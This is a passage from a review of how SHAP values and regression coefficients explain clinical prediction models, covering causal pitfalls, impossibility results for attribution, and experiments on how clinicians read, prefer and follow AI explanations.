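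To see which group was right about the gene, González removed it and retrained all the models. Average balanced accuracy fell only from 0.719 to 0.714. Balanced accuracy is the average of the proportions of responders and non-responders that a model classifies correctly, so guessing gives 0.5. Removing the HLA allele as well reduced it to 0.629, and every family did worse. With the HLA allele alone, it was 0.686.

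With 199 peptides, the drops in accuracy without the gene are hard to distinguish from chance. Linear discriminant analysis, the most accurate model, lost 0.047, but its accuracy varied by about 0.10 between test groups. The decision tree lost 0.014 even though its SHAP values gave the gene no importance.

The gene has a high SHAP share because most of the 173 genes in the data occur only once, and a model with a separate weight for each gene can fit that weight to a single peptide. Changing the gene then changes the prediction a lot. The SHAP values are faithful to the model, but the model has memorised its training data. González computed them on the same 199 peptides used to fit the models. On new peptides, most of which would come from genes not in the training data, the gene would probably have mattered much less.

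In the published shares, logistic regression and the neural network rank all seven predictors in the same order. Two random rankings would match this way once in 5,040 times, and a researcher who compared only those two models would probably have reported the ranking as robust. Logistic regression and the random forest have a rank correlation of 0.18. This disagreement was the useful result because it gave González a reason to investigate the gene, even though such a low correlation looks like a failure of explanation.

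The tree-based models also shared more than the data. The decision tree's settings required at least five peptides in each final group, and only one gene occurred that often, so the tree could hardly have used any of the others. The tree's low share for the gene was correct, but partly because these settings made a high share unlikely.

### The shuffled-label control

González then tested how much SHAP importance a meaningless column would receive. The procedure works for any categorical predictor with many values, such as a patient's surgeon, postcode or diagnosis code:

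1. Fit the model to the real data and compute each predictor's share of the total mean absolute SHAP.
2. Shuffle the category labels at random among the cases. Each label remains as common as before but no longer has any connection with the outcome.
3. Refit the model to the shuffled data, with the same settings, and compute the shares again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times (González used five shuffles) and average the results.
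5. Divide the real share by the average shuffled share. A ratio near 1 means that the predictor received no more importance than a meaningless column with the same categories.

| Predictor and model | Real share ÷ shuffled share |
|---|---|
| Gene, logistic regression | 1.00 |
| Gene, second linear classifier | 0.98 |
| Gene, linear discriminant analysis | 1.04 |
| Gene, neural network | 1.01 |
| Gene, support vector machine | 1.45 |
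| Gene, nearest neighbours | 0.95 |
| HLA allele, six tree-based models | 2.31 to 4.30 |

In four of the five models that had ranked the gene first, a random gene label was as "important" as the real one. González draws no conclusion from the support vector machine's 1.45 because its results varied implausibly little between shuffles. The HLA allele clearly passed the test in all the tree-based models, which is consistent with accuracy falling when González removed it.

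A predictor can fail the test and still be useful. In linear discriminant analysis, the HLA allele did no better than its shuffled version, yet removing it from a model that already lacked the gene reduced the balanced accuracy from 0.713 to 0.649. The test compares shares of a total, and the gene column takes about 80% in both the real and the shuffled data, so other predictors have little room to stand out. González also shuffled the gene, HLA allele and tumour type together, which makes it harder to judge any one of them. Shuffling one column at a time would give a clearer answer.

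### How much agreement is worth

Agreement between models can still be some evidence that a ranking is right. Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, tested this with simulated data, where the correct ranking is known. They were concerned that business researchers often treat explanations of a model as facts about the world, for example by reading a SHAP chart as a list of what makes customers leave. Of the 181 papers they reviewed that used SHAP or LIME, 42.5% did this, compared with 16.1% in leading journals.

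They generated 81 datasets of 5,000 cases each, varying the number of predictors, how strongly the predictors were correlated, and how many curves and interactions the true formula contained. For each dataset, they trained several types of model, chose the best, and compared its ranking of predictors by mean absolute SHAP value with the ranking from applying SHAP to the true formula. They also tested whether raising a predictor moved its SHAP value in the same direction as the true outcome.

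SHAP rankings matched the true ranking well on average, but for some datasets the correlation was only about 0.5. Better predictions made a correct explanation more likely but did not guarantee one. In one dataset, two models were almost equally accurate, yet a predictor that ranked first in one ranked 11th of 20 in the other. Correlated predictors were the main cause of these problems.

Wang and colleagues then took the ten best models for each dataset, which differed in accuracy by at most three percentage points, and measured how well the models agreed. The table shows how closely this agreement was related to the correctness of the SHAP explanations across the datasets.

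| Type of agreement between the models | Correlation with a correct ranking | Correlation with correct directions |
|---|---|---|
| Similar SHAP rankings | 0.792 | 0.326 |
| Same predictions | 0.088 | 0.344 |

The correlation of 0.792 is strong. If each model's ranking is the truth plus its own random error, smaller errors make the rankings both more alike and more accurate. When equally accurate models disagree, a reader has good reason to distrust all their rankings. But similarity between rankings was a much weaker guide to whether the models had the directions right. Based on the squared correlations, a straight-line relationship accounts for 63% of the variation for ranking but only 11% for direction.

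These figures probably overstate how reassuring agreement would be in a hospital. The simulated records had no misfiled test results, no results missing because doctors chose not to order the test, and no unmeasured causes of the outcome, so most of the errors that real models share could not occur. The study also compared models of similar accuracy, whereas the forest in the septic shock study reportedly predicted much better than the regression. Averaging the explanations of ten models made the directions somewhat more accurate, but the explanations for some datasets were still badly wrong. Wang and colleagues recommend using SHAP to suggest hypotheses and other methods to test them.

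### A drug given to sicker patients

Even a ranking that correctly describes the data may not describe what causes the outcome. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are severely ill, and a drug halves each patient's odds of death. Doctors give the drug to 80% of the severely ill patients and 20% of the others.

| Patients | Risk of death without the drug | Risk of death with the drug |
|---|---|---|
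| Mildly ill | 10% | 5% |
| Severely ill | 40% | 25% |
| All patients | 16% | 21% |

The drug helps both groups, but treated patients die more often because most of them were severely ill to begin with. If the records do not include severity, a logistic regression gives the drug a coefficient of +0.34, an odds ratio of 1.4. Half of the patients take the drug, so its SHAP value is +0.17 for those who do and −0.17 for those who don't. Boosted trees would learn the same risks, 16% for untreated patients and 21% for treated patients, and would have practically the same SHAP values. A doctor who read these values as the drug's effect would stop prescribing a drug that saves lives. More data would bring the two models closer together but would not correct for the missing severity.

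Adding severity to the regression corrects the drug's coefficient to −0.69, an odds ratio of 0.5. Severity gets a coefficient of +1.79, an odds ratio of 6. A paper would print both odds ratios in the same table, and most readers would interpret them in the same way. Westreich and Greenland (2013), in *The Table 2 Fallacy*, explain why this is a mistake. (The name comes from the place where epidemiological papers usually print their adjusted results.)

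The drug's odds ratio of 0.5 is its total effect on death, since severity is the only thing that influences both treatment and death in this example. The odds ratio of 6 beside it in the table is the direct effect of severity, which compares severely and mildly ill patients who receive the same treatment. In this hospital, severely ill patients are more likely to get the drug, which offsets some of their extra risk, so comparing all severely ill patients with all mildly ill ones gives an odds ratio of 3.9. Both odds ratios for severity are correct, but the 6 leaves out the effect severity has through treatment.

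Westreich and Greenland give the example of a study of whether HIV infection increases the risk of stroke, adjusted for age and smoking. They assume that smoking can affect the chance of infection, and that age can affect both smoking and infection. The HIV coefficient is then a total effect. The smoking coefficient leaves out any effect of smoking through HIV, and the age coefficient leaves out any effect through smoking or HIV.

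The problem gets worse if something unmeasured, such as poverty, affects both smoking and stroke. The HIV coefficient is still valid, because adjusting for smoking also removes poverty's influence on that comparison. But the smoking coefficient now includes some of the effect of poverty. The age coefficient is also biased, because holding smoking fixed creates a link between age and poverty. Among people who smoke the same amount, those whose age made smoking unlikely are more likely to have had another reason to smoke, such as poverty.

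A single regression adjusts every predictor for all the others, but different causal questions need different adjustments, as *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* points out. *Reflection on modern methods* therefore advises fitting a separate model for each effect of interest. Westreich and Greenland suggest either fitting separate models or reporting only the main exposure and putting the adjustment variables in a footnote. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a guide for stroke researchers, considers the coefficients of adjustment variables not worth reporting.

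A clinical prediction model usually has no main exposure. Its developers chose the predictors because they improved the predictions, so the model may have no coefficient that measures a total effect. Westreich, Edwards and Van Smeden (2021), in *Comment on Williamson et al. (OpenSAFELY)*, raised the Table 2 fallacy as a concern about a study of risk factors for death from COVID-19.

The fallacy also applies to SHAP. A regression's SHAP values are calculated directly from its coefficients, so they have the same causal meaning. A SHAP chart for a forest also shows one bar for every predictor in a single model, without distinguishing total effects from direct or confounded ones. The same problem affects interventional SHAP, because the interventions that Janzing and colleagues describe change the model's inputs, not the patient.

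*cc-Shapley* (2026) gives an example in which a carbohydrate-rich breakfast appears to protect against diabetes. This can happen when the model also includes a blood sugar reading, because breakfast raises blood sugar. Among people with the same high reading, those who have just eaten are less likely to have diabetes. The model is right to use breakfast this way, and a regression would also give breakfast a negative coefficient. Only knowledge of how the body works, which is not in the dataset, shows that breakfast itself is not protective. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) also concludes that repairing Shapley-based importance requires causal reasoning.

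### What the impossibility results rule out

A clinician might ask only how the model's output would change if one input were slightly higher, not what causes the outcome in the body. In a regression without curves or interactions, the coefficient gives this change exactly. A SHAP value may not give it, even if it is calculated perfectly.

In the earlier example of body temperature, the SHAP value was x² − 1, where x is the distance from the safest temperature in standard deviations. A patient half a standard deviation above the safest temperature has a SHAP value of −0.75, which looks protective, but a slightly higher temperature would increase the predicted risk. The value is negative because this patient is closer to the safest temperature than most others, and it does not describe the slope of the curve at that temperature.

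Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their theorem covers every method with two properties. First, the values the method assigns to a patient's predictors must add up to the difference between that patient's prediction and the average prediction. Second, if the model is a sum of separate functions of each predictor, the value assigned to a predictor must depend only on that predictor's function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

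Suppose someone sees only these values and wants to know whether the output rises or falls when a predictor increases slightly. No rule can guarantee better results than guessing across all the models the theorem allows. The worst-case sensitivity and specificity of any such rule add up to at most 1.

The proof keeps the model's behaviour near the patient fixed and changes it elsewhere. This alters the average prediction, and so the patient's SHAP value. The proof requires some background patients to lie outside that neighbourhood, and a type of model flexible enough to behave differently in different places. Most neural networks are flexible enough, but a linear model is not, because its slope is the same everywhere.

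In the models constructed to prove the theorem, every method with the two properties gives the predictor the same value. SHAP and integrated gradients, computed with the same background, would therefore agree perfectly and mislead the user in the same way.

Bilodeau and colleagues also trained neural networks that were not designed to defeat SHAP, using five tabular and three image datasets. They tested whether SHAP could show if the output was sensitive to an input, and which way to change that input to raise the output. SHAP's results were close to guessing in almost every case, while simpler methods that use only inputs close to the one being explained sometimes did much better on the tabular data. These experiments did not include boosted trees or forests, the models that clinical papers most often explain with SHAP.

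Another reply is that SHAP compares a patient with the background population, so failing to describe small changes is no fault in itself. That seems fair, but the clinician still doesn't know how the prediction would change if an input changed. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest changing the input and running the model again. Doing this thoroughly for many inputs at once can take thousands of runs, but a doctor who wants to know what the model would predict at a systolic pressure of 150 instead of 130 needs only one more run.

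*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that attribution can fail even for very simple functions if they contain one group of correlated predictors. It also proves that assigning importance to groups of predictors can succeed where assigning it to individual predictors cannot.

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, object to Shapley values for a different reason. They show that a predictor can have a non-zero Shapley value when it is irrelevant to a decision, and a Shapley value of zero when it is relevant. They call a predictor relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set. Such a set consists of some of the patient's predictor values, which together guarantee the decision whatever the other values are. If any one is removed, the rest no longer guarantee it.

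One of their examples has the same form as the following ward alarm. The alarm goes off for surgical patients if test A is positive and for everyone else if test B is positive. A surgical patient with a negative test A and a positive test B triggers no alarm, and test B is irrelevant because the surgery and the negative test A already rule one out. If all combinations of inputs are equally likely, the Shapley values are −0.25 for surgery, −0.375 for test A and +0.125 for test B. Test B gets a positive value because, in coalitions that leave out the surgery, a positive result makes an alarm more likely.

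Their analysis assumes yes/no inputs with every combination equally likely, which is very different from real patient data. According to their follow-up, *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), the original method, which searches every possible function, does not scale beyond a few inputs. Their proposed alternative counts only relevant predictors and is hard to compute for complex models.

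By their definition of relevance, explanations of an ordinary regression would also be faulty. Suppose a hospital flags every patient whose SORT risk is above 10%. The 82-year-old woman has a risk of 17% and no cancer. The absence of cancer can never help put her above 10%, so by their definition it is irrelevant to the decision. Its SHAP value is still negative if any of the background patients have cancer, and most doctors would find that reasonable, because cancer would have raised her risk to 28%. The dispute is partly about whether an explanation should account for the decision or for the size of the risk.

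### Acting on a ranking

Whether a clinician should act on a ranking of predictors depends on the decision. To decide whom to monitor, a clinician needs accurate predicted risks and a sensible threshold, and may not need a ranking. The thyroid regression and XGBoost models ranked predictors similarly but would have flagged very different numbers of patients. A clinician deciding what to treat needs to know the effect of the treatment, which neither coefficients nor SHAP values provide unless the study was designed to estimate it.

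*Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, a study of fertility treatment, recommends using its SHAP values to counsel patients about their chance of a live birth. But it warns that the SHAP importance of embryo quality does not show that changing embryo quality would change that chance.

An explanation can also show a nurse something to check now, such as a falling oxygen saturation. The Queensland researchers compared explanations with the measurement that later set off the alarm. For this purpose, their comparison is better evidence than agreement between two models, because the alarm record did not come from either model.

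## What clinicians do with explanations, and with explanations that conflict

An explanation that describes a model correctly may still not help a patient, because a clinician may misread it, ignore it or make a mistake by following it. Suppose SORT's web calculator displayed a SHAP chart beside the 82-year-old woman's 17% risk. Researchers could ask whether her surgeon reads the chart correctly (understanding) and wants it (preference). They could also measure how far the surgeon's own estimate moves towards 17% (acceptance of advice) and whether the woman gets better care as a result, such as an intensive-care bed if she needs one (quality of decisions).

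A good result on one of these outcomes is weak evidence about the others. In recent studies, clinicians mostly read SHAP charts correctly and liked them. Explanations made clinicians follow the advice more closely in one experiment and made no measurable difference in two others. The best evidence on whether decisions improve comes from studies of skin images rather than SHAP charts.

### Reading a SHAP chart

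Clinicians can learn to read SHAP values with few errors. In *Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values*, Watson, Staples and colleagues (2026) tested 15 nurses and 15 doctors or other providers on a tool for diagnosing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each clinician completed eight assessments using real patients' data, and saw the tool's display with and without interventional SHAP values. They interpreted the values correctly in 235 of the 240 assessments (98%), and all 30 preferred the display with SHAP values.

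In all 240 assessments, including the five in which they had misread the SHAP values, the clinicians also said that the values had improved their understanding of how the algorithm reached its result. Their reports of better understanding are therefore not proof that they read the values correctly.

The tool appears to be the Sepsis ImmunoScore, from the Chicago company Prenosis. MedTech Dive reports that it was the first AI sepsis tool authorised by the US FDA. Watson and at least three of the other researchers had also worked on the paper reporting the tool's development and validation, so this was not an independent test. The study did not examine whether anyone treated a patient differently. *The Sepsis ImmunoScore Predicts Sepsis, Mortality, and Deterioration Better than Clinical Scores*, which compares the tool with older scores in 6,027 patients, acknowledges that only a prospective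 study could show its effect on care.

*Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, by contrast, found no significant change in health professionals' understanding of how the model produced its recommendation. It compared their answers to the same questions with and without an explanation, and their satisfaction and trust did not change significantly either. Between 57% and 74% had already responded favourably to questions about the recommendation alone, which left less room for improvement. The wording of the questions may matter too. Watson and colleagues asked whether SHAP had helped, which is easy to say yes to, while people who rate the recommendation with and without an explanation aren't led towards a particular answer.

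A clinician who scores full marks on a test of interpretation can still draw the wrong conclusion from a chart. For example, taking blood pressure drugs raises a woman's predicted risk in PREVENT, and a clinician might wrongly conclude that she would be safer without them.

### What clinicians prefer

SHAP also does well when clinicians compare several kinds of explanation. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (Haas, Högemann and Thomas, 2026) reports interviews with 15 German professionals who treat heart disease. A model had used seven clinical measurements to predict that a patient's heart failure would worsen, and all the participants saw three explanations of that prediction: a SHAP chart, a counterfactual (which changes in the measurements would have changed the prediction) and an anchor (a short rule that is enough to determine the prediction). Most preferred SHAP because they found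 the chart intuitive, although one participant did not know what a SHAP value was. They valued the counterfactuals for suggesting what to do but had reservations about basing treatment on them. They found the anchors superficial.

The study that comes closest to directly comparing built-in and added explanations used a Bayesian network (a diagram of linked probabilities) rather than a regression. Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, asked ten doctors in Pavia to each review ten COVID-19 patients whom two models had classified as needing hospital or home care. For each patient, the doctor saw the network's own explanation and two explanations of a boosted-tree model. One was a SHAP chart, and the other was a set of if-then rules that a method called AraucanaXAI derived from a small decision tree grown around the patient's case.

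The doctors chose SHAP as the most suitable explanation in 58% of their reviews. Infectious disease specialists chose it 72% of the time, but emergency physicians chose it only 44% of the time and the if-then rules 36% of the time. One emergency physician said the rules resembled the mental flowcharts that emergency doctors already use. Two doctors who thought aloud while they worked spent an average of 17 seconds on each SHAP chart, 20 to 30 seconds on the network and over 30 seconds on the rules.

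The network received the lowest ratings, but that is weak evidence against intrinsic explanations in general. Bergomi and colleagues suggest that the network's design, or too little training in how to read it, may explain the low ratings. A regression's table of points is much simpler than a network diagram and more familiar to doctors. The comparison also changed both the model and the explanation, as did the comparisons of coefficients with a forest's SHAP values.

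People's preferences between explanation methods may sometimes depend more on whether the explanation is text or a chart than on the method itself. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared SHAP with Occlusion-1, a simpler method that removes one input at a time and records how the output changes. Medical students and members of the public reported understanding and trusting Occlusion-1 more. Once the researchers took format into account, the only remaining advantage was for Occlusion-1 presented as text over SHAP presented as a chart. So if a hospital's nurses report disliking SHAP, they might only dislike the bar charts.

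Most developers don't ask clinicians to assess their models' explanations. Haas and colleagues cite a review of 213 studies of AI in heart disease, in which almost half did not evaluate their explanations and only 11% used feedback from health professionals. When developers do ask, the panel can be very small. *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery* had five clinicians from one institution rate its SHAP explanations, and rightly warns that their favourable scores are not evidence of clinical benefit.

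### Following the advice

The usual measure of acceptance is weight on advice, which is how far people move towards a recommendation as a share of the distance they could have moved:

weight on advice = (initial answer − final answer) / (initial answer − advice)

The weight on advice is 0.5 if a doctor plans to order two units of blood, the software recommends four, and the doctor orders three. It is 0 if the doctor ignores the recommendation and 1 if the doctor adopts it.

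*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) reports an experiment with 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before operations. They made decisions about written cases before and after receiving advice from a computer. The advice was either the result alone, the result with a SHAP chart, or the result with a SHAP chart and a written clinical interpretation. The order of the three versions varied between participants.

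| Clinicians | Result only | Result and SHAP | Result, SHAP and clinical interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 63 (approximate) | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Faculty (the most senior) | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Fellows | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Residents | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Surgical departments | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Emergency departments | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.83 |

Faculty gave the least weight to the result alone, and adding an explanation changed their behaviour the most. Clinicians in surgical departments barely responded to the SHAP chart, and the differences between their three figures could easily be due to chance (p = 0.67). Scores for trust, satisfaction and ease of use rose along with acceptance.

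The written interpretation added about as much to acceptance as the SHAP chart had. The text may have helped clinicians understand the SHAP values, or it may have persuaded them on its own. A fourth version with the text but no chart would have separated these possibilities. Higher acceptance is also an improvement only if the advice is good, and the formula doesn't account for the quality of the advice.

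An experiment in Vienna found no benefit from explanations on the same measure. Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues (2023), in *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, asked 32 anaesthetists and intensive-care doctors to estimate the survival chances of 59 critically ill patients from their paper records. The doctors then saw a survival probability from what they believed was one of two AI systems and estimated again. The two systems gave the same probabilities, but only one displayed the factors that supposedly mattered most.

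The median weight on advice was 0.31 with the explanation and 0.35 without it, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.115). Overall, the doctors ignored the advice in about 30% of cases and typically moved halfway towards it in the rest. Laxar and colleagues planned their sample to detect a difference of 0.2, so they might have missed an effect as small as the 0.11 that SHAP added in the transfusion experiment. But in their sample, the median weight was lower with the explanation.

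The explanation was a fake chart that mixed real and invented factors, and the researchers had generated all its values at random. Months later, they asked the doctors how much they had trusted each system. Those who remembered gave a median of 7 out of 10 to the system with the explanation and 4 to the one without. The chart had apparently increased the doctors' trust without changing what they did. Some doctors had questioned the factors it showed, which may be why it didn't make the advice more persuasive.

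Small changes in these estimates could still matter for patients. The doctors also decided whether to admit each patient to intensive care, and the estimated chance that they would was 50% when they put survival at about 51%. Each extra percentage point of estimated survival multiplied the odds of admission by 1.16. The advice typically moved a survival estimate by four points, which near 51% corresponds to the chance of admission rising from 50% to about 64% or falling to about 36%.

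Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, gave 86 intensive-care doctors descriptions of patients with sepsis and asked them to prescribe doses of intravenous fluid and a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. Each doctor prescribed for 16 of 24 patients, some with no help, some after seeing other doctors' doses, some after seeing an AI's suggested doses, and some after seeing the AI's doses with a simple display of feature importance as an explanation. The table shows how far doses differed, in either direction, from those of doctors who had no help with the same patient.

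| Help provided | Change in fluid (ml per hour) | Change in vasopressor (µg per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 (p = 0.872) | 0.04 (p = 0.201) |
| AI suggestion | 90 (p = 0.002) | 0.05 (p = 0.010) |
| AI suggestion with explanation | 85 (p = 0.007) | 0.05 (p = 0.002) |

The sizes of the changes are uncertain, because two groups of doctors with no help would also have prescribed somewhat different amounts. That is presumably why a change of 70 ml can be so far from significant. Adding the explanation made almost no difference to the AI's influence. The doctors took about 80 seconds per patient in every condition, so they may hardly have looked at the explanation.

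Nagendran and colleagues offer several other possible reasons. The AI's suggestion may already have had as much influence as it could without an explanation. The display may also have been too basic to persuade anyone, or it may have discouraged doctors, since several commented that the listed variables made little physiological sense. Nobody knows the correct dose for these patients, so the experiment cannot show whether the AI or its explanations improved the prescriptions.

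The doctors' opinions of the explanations were also a poor guide to how the explanations affected them. On average they rated usefulness at about 2 out of 5, and those who gave higher ratings did not stay closer to the AI's doses. This weakens the many studies that only ask clinicians whether an explanation is useful. In Vienna, though, the doctors' estimates of how much the software had influenced them matched their weight on advice quite well (a correlation of 0.81). Doctors may therefore know how closely they followed a system without knowing how much its explanation contributed.

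### Whether decisions get better

To measure decision quality, researchers need cases with known answers, including some that the AI gets wrong. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, used images of skin conditions and recruited 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead researcher's department, Columbia DBMI. The figures here come from the 2025 preprint.

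Some participants saw only the AI's prediction and confidence. Others also saw a heat map of the parts of the image that had influenced the prediction, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, a language model that newer ones have long surpassed. None of the explanations was a SHAP chart.

The members of the public had to tell melanoma from harmless moles. They were right 69.7% of the time on their own and 75.8% with the AI, which correctly classified 10 of the 12 images each person saw. The table shows how their accuracy changed, in percentage points.

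| Shown with the prediction | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The written explanation had the largest effect in both columns. People followed the AI more when it gave reasons, whether or not it was right. The written explanation raised accuracy more overall (+7.7 points, versus +4.8 for the confidence alone) because the AI was right most of the time. If people reacted the same way to an AI that was right only half the time, the written explanation would lower their accuracy by about 3.9 points and the confidence alone by 3.0.

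The physicians had the harder task of naming the disease in their own words, and without help their first choice was correct for only 11.5% of images. The AI's suggestions raised this by over 20 points overall, with a gain of 25.8 points with the confidence alone and 17.7 with the written explanation. The preprint's 8.1-point difference between these groups is not statistically significant (p = 0.27), so it is fair to say only that the explanations did not measurably help. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, a news report from MIT, goes further and says that clinicians did best with no explanation.

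Wrong AI predictions had almost no effect on the physicians' accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected them. That may be partly true, but the physicians were right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy had little room to fall. If a physician switched from one wrong disease to the AI's wrong disease, the accuracy score would not change. A better test would count how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong answers.

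Xu and colleagues tested the role of expertise by giving 320 medical students the same task as the physicians. More of the students were "deferential", meaning they were correct only when the AI was. This measure mixes deference with lack of skill. A doctor who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would get two difficult images wrong 78% of the time, and would then count as deferential. We should therefore expect the deferential group to perform worse without help, as Xu and colleagues found.

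Some participants made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer, and others saw the AI's answer first. Among physicians who received written explanations, the proportion who were deferential was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's answer first. However, seeing it first did not significantly change final accuracy.

One benefit of the written explanations was that physicians' confidence tracked their accuracy more closely, with a correlation of 0.49 compared with 0.08 without AI. This could matter in practice even if the first diagnosis is no better, because a doctor who knows when to be unsure can ask a colleague.

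Explanations have improved decisions in at least one experiment with specialists. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 76 dermatologists diagnosed melanoma more accurately with predictions and explanations than with predictions alone (p = 0.013), and the gain was unrelated to their experience. As the title suggests, the researchers designed the system to give explanations like a dermatologist's. An earlier paper on such a system, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, describes explanations that combine text with marked regions of the image. A doctor can check "irregular border" by looking at the border, but can't check that urgency should add 1.16 to the log-odds by looking at a patient.

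### Agreeing with a wrong prediction

Over-reliance is also a concern with tabular data, the usual input for regressions and SHAP. In Pavia, Bergomi and colleagues chose cases so that half of the predictions each doctor saw were wrong. The doctors still agreed with 86% of all predictions, so they must have accepted at least 72% of the wrong ones, even if they accepted every correct one.

A "wrong" prediction here is one that differed from what doctors had actually decided during the pandemic, so the result may be less alarming than it looks. Some of those decisions were probably close calls, and the two doctors who thought aloud seemed to find the misclassified patients harder to judge. The five correct predictions also always came first, which gave the doctors time to start trusting the system. Nobody recorded the doctors' opinions before they saw a prediction, and every case came with all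 three explanations. The high agreement may therefore come from the predictions, the explanations or the order of the cases.

Other experiments point to a similar risk. Haas and colleagues describe one in which radiologists with heat maps were more accurate than those without, but overruled the model less often when it was wrong. Nagendran and colleagues cite a test of a tool for choosing psychiatric drugs, in which explanations did not keep doctors from being misled by deliberately bad recommendations. In these experiments, explanations did not help clinicians catch the model's errors, and sometimes made it harder, even though many people want explanations for that purpose.

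### When explanations disagree

Intensive-care staff seem much less troubled by conflicting explanations than data scientists. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (2026), Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive-care units. The clinicians saw a prototype of an alert tool built on the Queensland deterioration models. For each of two patients, the prototype displayed the top three factors from each of two explanation methods.

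For one patient, method 1's top factor was the vital sign that later set off the alarm, while method 2 did not include that sign among its three factors. For the other patient, both methods listed the right vital sign but ranked it differently. The clinicians did not consider either disagreement a major problem, provided the alert itself was accurate. A senior nurse said that staff would always respond to an alert, even if "the explanation's not that great", because they would then work out what was wrong with the patient.

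This fits how they would use the tool. Twelve of the 14 described explanations as a prompt to review the patient or as something to weigh with everything else they knew. Three pointed out that different explanations can lead to the same decision, much as different pieces of evidence can support one diagnosis. The data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues questioned often had no principled way to choose between conflicting explanations, but a nurse can examine the patient directly, for example by counting breaths.

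However, every alert in the interviews was correct. Rahman and colleagues chose such cases to find out whether a poor explanation would lead clinicians to dismiss a good prediction. On a ward, nobody knows at the time whether an alert is correct, and most alerts may be false. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients will deteriorate, and a model flags 40 of them along with 10% of the other 950. Of its 135 alerts, 95 would be false. Clinicians said they tolerate conflicting explanations of accurate alerts, but the interviews did not cover how they would respond to conflicting explanations of false ones.

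Conflicting explanations for a false alert could be useful if they made a doctor look twice before starting treatment. They could also waste time, or let the doctor pick whichever explanation supported a decision already made. The interviews contain hints of this kind of picking. Twelve clinicians said they trusted a tool more when it agreed with their own thinking, and a senior doctor preferred method 2 for one of the patients because "it fits with my ground truth". If that was the patient for whom method 2 missed the vital sign behind the alarm, the doctor found the less accurate explanation more convincing.

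Some clinicians saw drawbacks. Three said that ambiguous factors could confuse them, and a senior doctor wondered whether information without context might only make a decision less certain. A junior doctor expected such tools to become "bargaining chips" between clinical teams, since people trust data in black and white more than someone's intuition. Two teams that disagreed about a patient could then each quote the explanation that suited them. A senior nurse saw little value in length of stay as a factor, because staff already know that long stays are risky, yet it was the leading factor in many of the Queensland XGBoost explanations.

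This evidence also comes from interviews, and what clinicians say about explanations may not match what they do, as happened in the prescribing experiment. To measure how conflicting explanations affect what clinicians do, researchers would have to show some clinicians matching explanations and others conflicting ones, for both true and false alerts, and compare how the two groups acted.

### Telling two models apart

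The two explanation methods in the Australian interviews gave conflicting explanations for the same kind of alert, but a hospital may also have to choose between two models that predict equally well. Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, tested whether clinicians could distinguish between two such models using explanations of individual patients' predictions. They used American records of 85,432 men treated for prostate cancer to predict survival ten years after treatment.

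Clinicians expect that a more advanced cancer will never improve a patient's predicted survival, all else being equal. An ordinary XGBoost model and a neural network trained on the same data both violated this expectation, in different ways. Vallon and colleagues therefore surveyed clinicians about which predictors should change predicted survival in only one direction. They then trained a second XGBoost model constrained to follow the clinicians' answers, and it predicted about as well as the unconstrained one.

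They then ran a randomised experiment in which clinicians saw how the constrained and unconstrained models had each reached a prediction for the same patient. The more the models differed in how they handled that patient, the more clearly clinicians saw a difference.

This creates a problem for anyone who asks doctors to approve a model by looking at a few examples. Nearly all the men in this dataset had cancers at the same stage. (The average stage was 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.3, so at least about 87% must have been at stage II.) A model could make absurd predictions for the few patients at other stages, and the explanations for most patients might not reveal it. A hospital would need to show its doctors the patients on whom the models differ most.

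A preference for the constrained model would also be hard to interpret, because its rules came from clinicians and other clinicians would naturally find its explanations sensible. Preferring it makes sense if the unconstrained model has learned a quirk of the data, which seems likely when it predicts better survival for a more advanced cancer. But clinicians would presumably also object to a surprising pattern that was true, and Vallon and colleagues accept that models can find patterns in large datasets that doctors have missed.

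### Coefficients and SHAP for the same patient

None of these studies showed clinicians a regression's coefficients and SHAP values for the same patient. Bergomi and colleagues' study, which used a Bayesian network, came closest. Experiments that compared SHAP with no explanation can't substitute for such a study, because a doctor without SHAP might still have had a good table of coefficients.

The two displays could easily appear to conflict even when they describe the same formula. For a planned operation, as with SORT, one screen would show no effect and the other a lower risk, only because their baselines differ. An inexpensive experiment could test whether a surgeon would realise this or think one of the screens was broken.

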